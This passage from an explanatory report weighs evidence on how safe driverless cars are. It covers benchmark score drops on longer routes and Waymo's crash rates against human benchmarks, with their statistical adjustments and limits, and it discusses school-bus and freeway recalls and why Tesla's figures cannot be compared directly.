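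Scores still fall sharply on longer routes, and the version that scored 89.3 on 150-metre routes scored 42.1 on two-kilometre ones. The scoring alone could produce such a drop, even without compounding error, in which one mistake makes later ones more likely. If every 150 metres multiplied the score by 0.893, a two-kilometre route would end at about 22. The policy did better than that, probably because Bench2Drive puts a difficulty in every short route. To test for compounding error, a researcher would have to compare the error rate just after a mistake with the rate in similar traffic when the car has made none.

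It is also unclear how well high scores hold up when the surroundings change. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a CARLA benchmark that applies the logic of the dashboard test to whole drives. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes 100 pairs of routes, with the same road, traffic and goal within each pair. One route has a standard situation, and the other has a single change, such as an obstacle of unfamiliar appearance, an animal crossing or a completely blocked road. Some changes should not affect driving, while others require the car to stop. If a policy scores 90 on the standard routes and 60 on the changed ones, it has lost a third of its score, and the types of change that caused the drop show what it had been relying on.

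## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers on public roads

On public roads, unlike in a benchmark, no researcher chooses the difficulties a car will meet. A crash counts against the car whether or not its passengers thought it drove like a person. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, whose cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a fleet of about 4,000 cars making more than 500,000 paid trips a week.

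### Making two crash records comparable

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. To compare two rates fairly, a researcher has to count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road, which isn't possible with the raw records.

Driverless operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Until the rules changed in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above roughly $1,000, and they leave about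 half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Infobae's count of 797 Waymo crashes in six months therefore can't be compared with police figures.

Waymo's own comparison uses only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. It doesn't adjust the human rates of airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

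The two rates also need the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate covers only its own cars, so it should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers. Using the number of crashes instead would make driverless cars look about twice as dangerous by comparison.

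To compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo uses human crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

### What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's figures per million miles, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

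| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. If crashes happen independently, the 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

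Reductions differ by type of crash. The next table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo's cars had with the number the benchmark predicts over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
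| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |

Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest reduction in this comparison. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Odd braking by Waymo's cars may still surprise the drivers behind and cause some of these crashes, but not enough to make the cars more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind.

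Waymo's researchers also wrote the latest peer-reviewed analysis that the company cites, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. An earlier paper by the company's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Since then, the method has changed and the mileage has grown 38-fold, but the overall reduction has hardly changed.

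Teoh and colleagues worked from crash reports rather than from Waymo's analysis. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then read each remaining account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in almost 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, against 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving, according to Collision Repair Mag. The driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

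The judgments about what people would report are a weak point because they rely on accounts written by the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model make similar judgments and compared them with what operators entered in separate fields of the same reports. Among crashes where those fields listed a police agency, the model classified 46% as unreportable because the written account did not mention the police. The IIHS coders may have missed crashes for the same reason. But even if their count doubled from 64 to 128, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

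Jang also examines crashes in which the driverless car was empty, which made up 52% of driverless crashes. With nobody inside to be hurt, the same collision is less likely to count as an injury crash. Among crashes serious enough for Jang's comparison, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

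These figures allow a rough check on Waymo's 82%. If every car had carried passengers and injuries had risen in proportion, the reduction would be about 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would lower it to 59%. That is a strict test, since people do leave injury crashes unreported. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and that crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82%.

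Critics quoted by Infobae object that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims help to answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring driverless cars, summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Waymo says emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, emergency braking alone would prevent only about an eighth of all crashes.

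The results vary between cities. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may explain the low IIHS figure. Waymo's own injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in every city, but its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% above the human one, but over only 555,000 miles, a distance in which an average driver from the study would have about two crashes.

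### Whether the cars cause fewer deaths

Deaths are so rare that a good record can take hundreds of millions of miles to mean much. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the 95% level, makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

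Safe Home Alabama's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* gives a commonly quoted US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023. Showing that driverless cars have a lower rate would take about 238 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates that the rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, which raises the requirement to 272 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short even if they had involved no deaths.

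Waymo's record includes a fatal crash. The Tucson.com article *Data* reports from federal records that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by an oncoming car, which drove off. The Waymo can hardly have caused this crash by the usual standards, but the crash belongs in the comparison because the human figures also include crashes that the driver didn't cause. There may have been other fatal crashes, but probably no more than three in total, because Waymo counts only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, although that count leaves out cases for which the company couldn't get a police report.

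| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 per 100 million | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 per 100 million | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 per 100 million | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 per 100 million | 705 million |

Waymo has had one fatal crash, an observed rate of 0.37 per 100 million miles. That is a third of the national figure, but the true rate could be higher than the human one. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. Its cars added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace they would reach 431 million miles in spring 2027, which would be enough to test for a difference if no more fatal crashes occurred.

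A car twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. At 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles, it would have only a 22% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. Failing to show a reduction in deaths is therefore weak evidence against the car's safety, particularly when serious injuries have fallen so much.

The national rate is also only a rough comparison. It covers freeways, country roads and lorries, and it counts deaths, while the calculation counts fatal crashes involving a particular fleet. The rate is also still changing. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first six months.

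### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

The average for human drivers includes drunk and sleepy ones, so Streetsblog USA calls it a "way too low" bar. Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Engineers reconstruct the seconds before a conflict, put the modelled driver in the car's place, and calculate whether that driver would have braked or swerved in time.

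This can't produce a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in such an attentive state. It can only judge individual conflicts, and its verdict depends on how quickly the modelled driver reacts. A car travelling at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during a delay of $t$ seconds. It then needs another $v^2/2a$ to stop if it slows at a rate $a$. If an obstacle appears $D$ metres ahead and the car can't stop in time, it hits the obstacle at

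$$v_{\text{hit}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a(D-vt)},$$

as long as braking has begun before the car gets there.

Suppose a child steps out 9 metres ahead, and hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second.

| Speed when the child appears | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | Stops about 1 metre short |
| 17 mph | 0.75 seconds | Hits the child at about 8 mph |
| 17 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at about 14 mph |
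| 10 mph | 1 second | Stops about 3 metres short |

A car that hit the child at 8 mph would look better than an attentive human if the human's reaction delay in the model were set to one second, and worse if it were set to half a second. Anyone using the method should therefore publish results for a range of delays.

The last row shows a more serious problem, which is that the modelled driver takes over at the car's speed, when a careful person might already have been going slower. This issue is central to a real investigation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA records that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The news aggregator Head Topics reports in *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* that the car was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone,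 and that the agency is examining whether it was cautious enough. Comparing how the car and a modelled driver would react after the child appeared can't settle that question.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the road user who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The 82% is more informative, since a car that obeys speed limits and red lights will rarely start the kind of crash that a speeding driver does. Because the reconstructions include only cases in which people failed, they can't reveal situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

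### Failures that people seldom make

In autumn 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. When a bus stops with its red lights flashing, traffic has to wait until the lights go off. In the incident NHTSA describes, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its other side, passing close to students getting off.

Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus's signals ended. So the cars recognised when to stop but didn't reliably keep waiting. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported 6, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

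The correction may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB, the independent federal board that investigates transport accidents, is also examining incidents in Austin from January 2026.

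People pass stopped school buses too, so the violations alone don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. The sequence is odd, though, because few people would stop for a bus, see children getting off and then drive round it. Unlike human drivers, all the cars running the same software may also make the same mistake.

Head Topics reports that Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights when a fire cut the power in San Francisco in December 2025. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Human drivers usually treat a dark signal as a stop sign and take turns. Crash rates don't include this failure because the stalled cars didn't hit anything.

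Other faults involved closed roads. Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Head Topics counts at least 13 entries into closed construction zones in five weeks. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway service nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

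One of these recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, but it was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something briefly blocked its view. This looks like a failure to keep track of hidden state, since an officer who is out of view is still directing traffic. Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm that explanation.

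### Separating the car from the service

Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for help with an unclear situation. The company says that the agent supplies information that helps the car interpret its surroundings, and that an outside audit found the cars autonomous by industry standards. Even so, a crash rate measures the combined performance of the cars and the agents, who can contribute to both failures and good outcomes. For example, Head Topics describes a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after an agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

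Passengers care only whether the whole service is safe, but judging what the car can do alone requires more than the crash rate. Waymo's safety site doesn't report how often the cars request human help. The company could publish the number of requests per thousand miles and simulate what each car would have done if no one had answered.

The service area also affects the comparison. Analysts warn that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but still drove in. Waymo then removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service area while it worked on a fix. Removing those roads makes the service safer immediately, but it doesn't improve the car's ability to deal with deep water.

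Waymo's good results extend beyond its oldest markets. In Atlanta, its cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where the human benchmark predicts about 56. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.3 to 1.7 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 6.44. This is evidence that the cars' ability carries over to an unfamiliar city, provided that Waymo maps it first. It doesn't show how they would handle unmapped roads, while people often drive in places they have never been.

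### Why Tesla's figures need separate treatment

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. IIHS classifies systems of this kind as Level 2 on the standard automation scale and Waymo's as Level 4, which means it needs no supervision under certain conditions. A supervised system's crash rate depends partly on the driver. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. The car then crashes once every million miles, but without the driver it would crash once every 1,000. Tesla would have to publish data on takeovers, and on what would have happened without them, before anyone could estimate how well the software drives on its own. IIHS also warns that supervision has its own risks, because people tire of watching and trust the system too much.

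Tesla's driverless robotaxis need to be compared with other cars without including supervised miles. IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate its driverless crash rate, so crash reports alone can't show whether its driverless cars are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers.

Jang shows that crash records can easily mislead because companies fill them in differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator type for a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. A researcher who searches for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 by selecting only "None" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

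### Whether a low crash rate amounts to competence

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. On this view, a car that avoids injuries better than people do is competent, even if it drives strangely.

Waymo's success may come partly from driving unlike people. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, a 2020 forecast, estimated that better perception and freedom from drowsiness or drink would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, the cars would have to put safety ahead of convenience in ways that many drivers don't. The later IIHS study found a 68% reduction for Waymo, about twice the forecast for better perception and sober, alert driving. The comparison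 is only suggestive because the forecast covered a different mix of roads and crashes, but it is consistent with Waymo's cars avoiding crashes partly by driving more patiently than people.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than people "on a limited scale", but doesn't think the current reporting system can monitor a large expansion. The freeway recalls support their caution, since Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

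Correlated failures are harder to rule out, because the intervals in this section assume that crashes happen independently. A shared fault would have to be enormous to change the conclusion for injuries of all kinds, but a smaller one could change it for serious injuries. Waymo's advantage there is about 0.20 crashes per million miles, or 200 per billion. A faulty update that caused 200 serious crashes in a single day, once every billion miles on average, would cancel that advantage, and there would be a 76% chance of seeing no such day in 271 million miles. Nothing in the record suggests that a fault this severe exists, and one car in twenty would have to crash that day. But the power cut and the school buses show that many cars can fail in the same way, so a favorable average is weaker evidence against this risk than its narrow interval suggests.

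The crash record is still strong evidence that Waymo's service can avoid injuring people on mapped city streets. The strange failures don't weaken that evidence because they involve other parts of driving, such as stopping for a school bus or letting an ambulance through. Nobody has yet published a fair comparison with human drivers on those tasks. Cameras on school buses could provide one by recording how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass the same buses, as a share of the times each had to stop.
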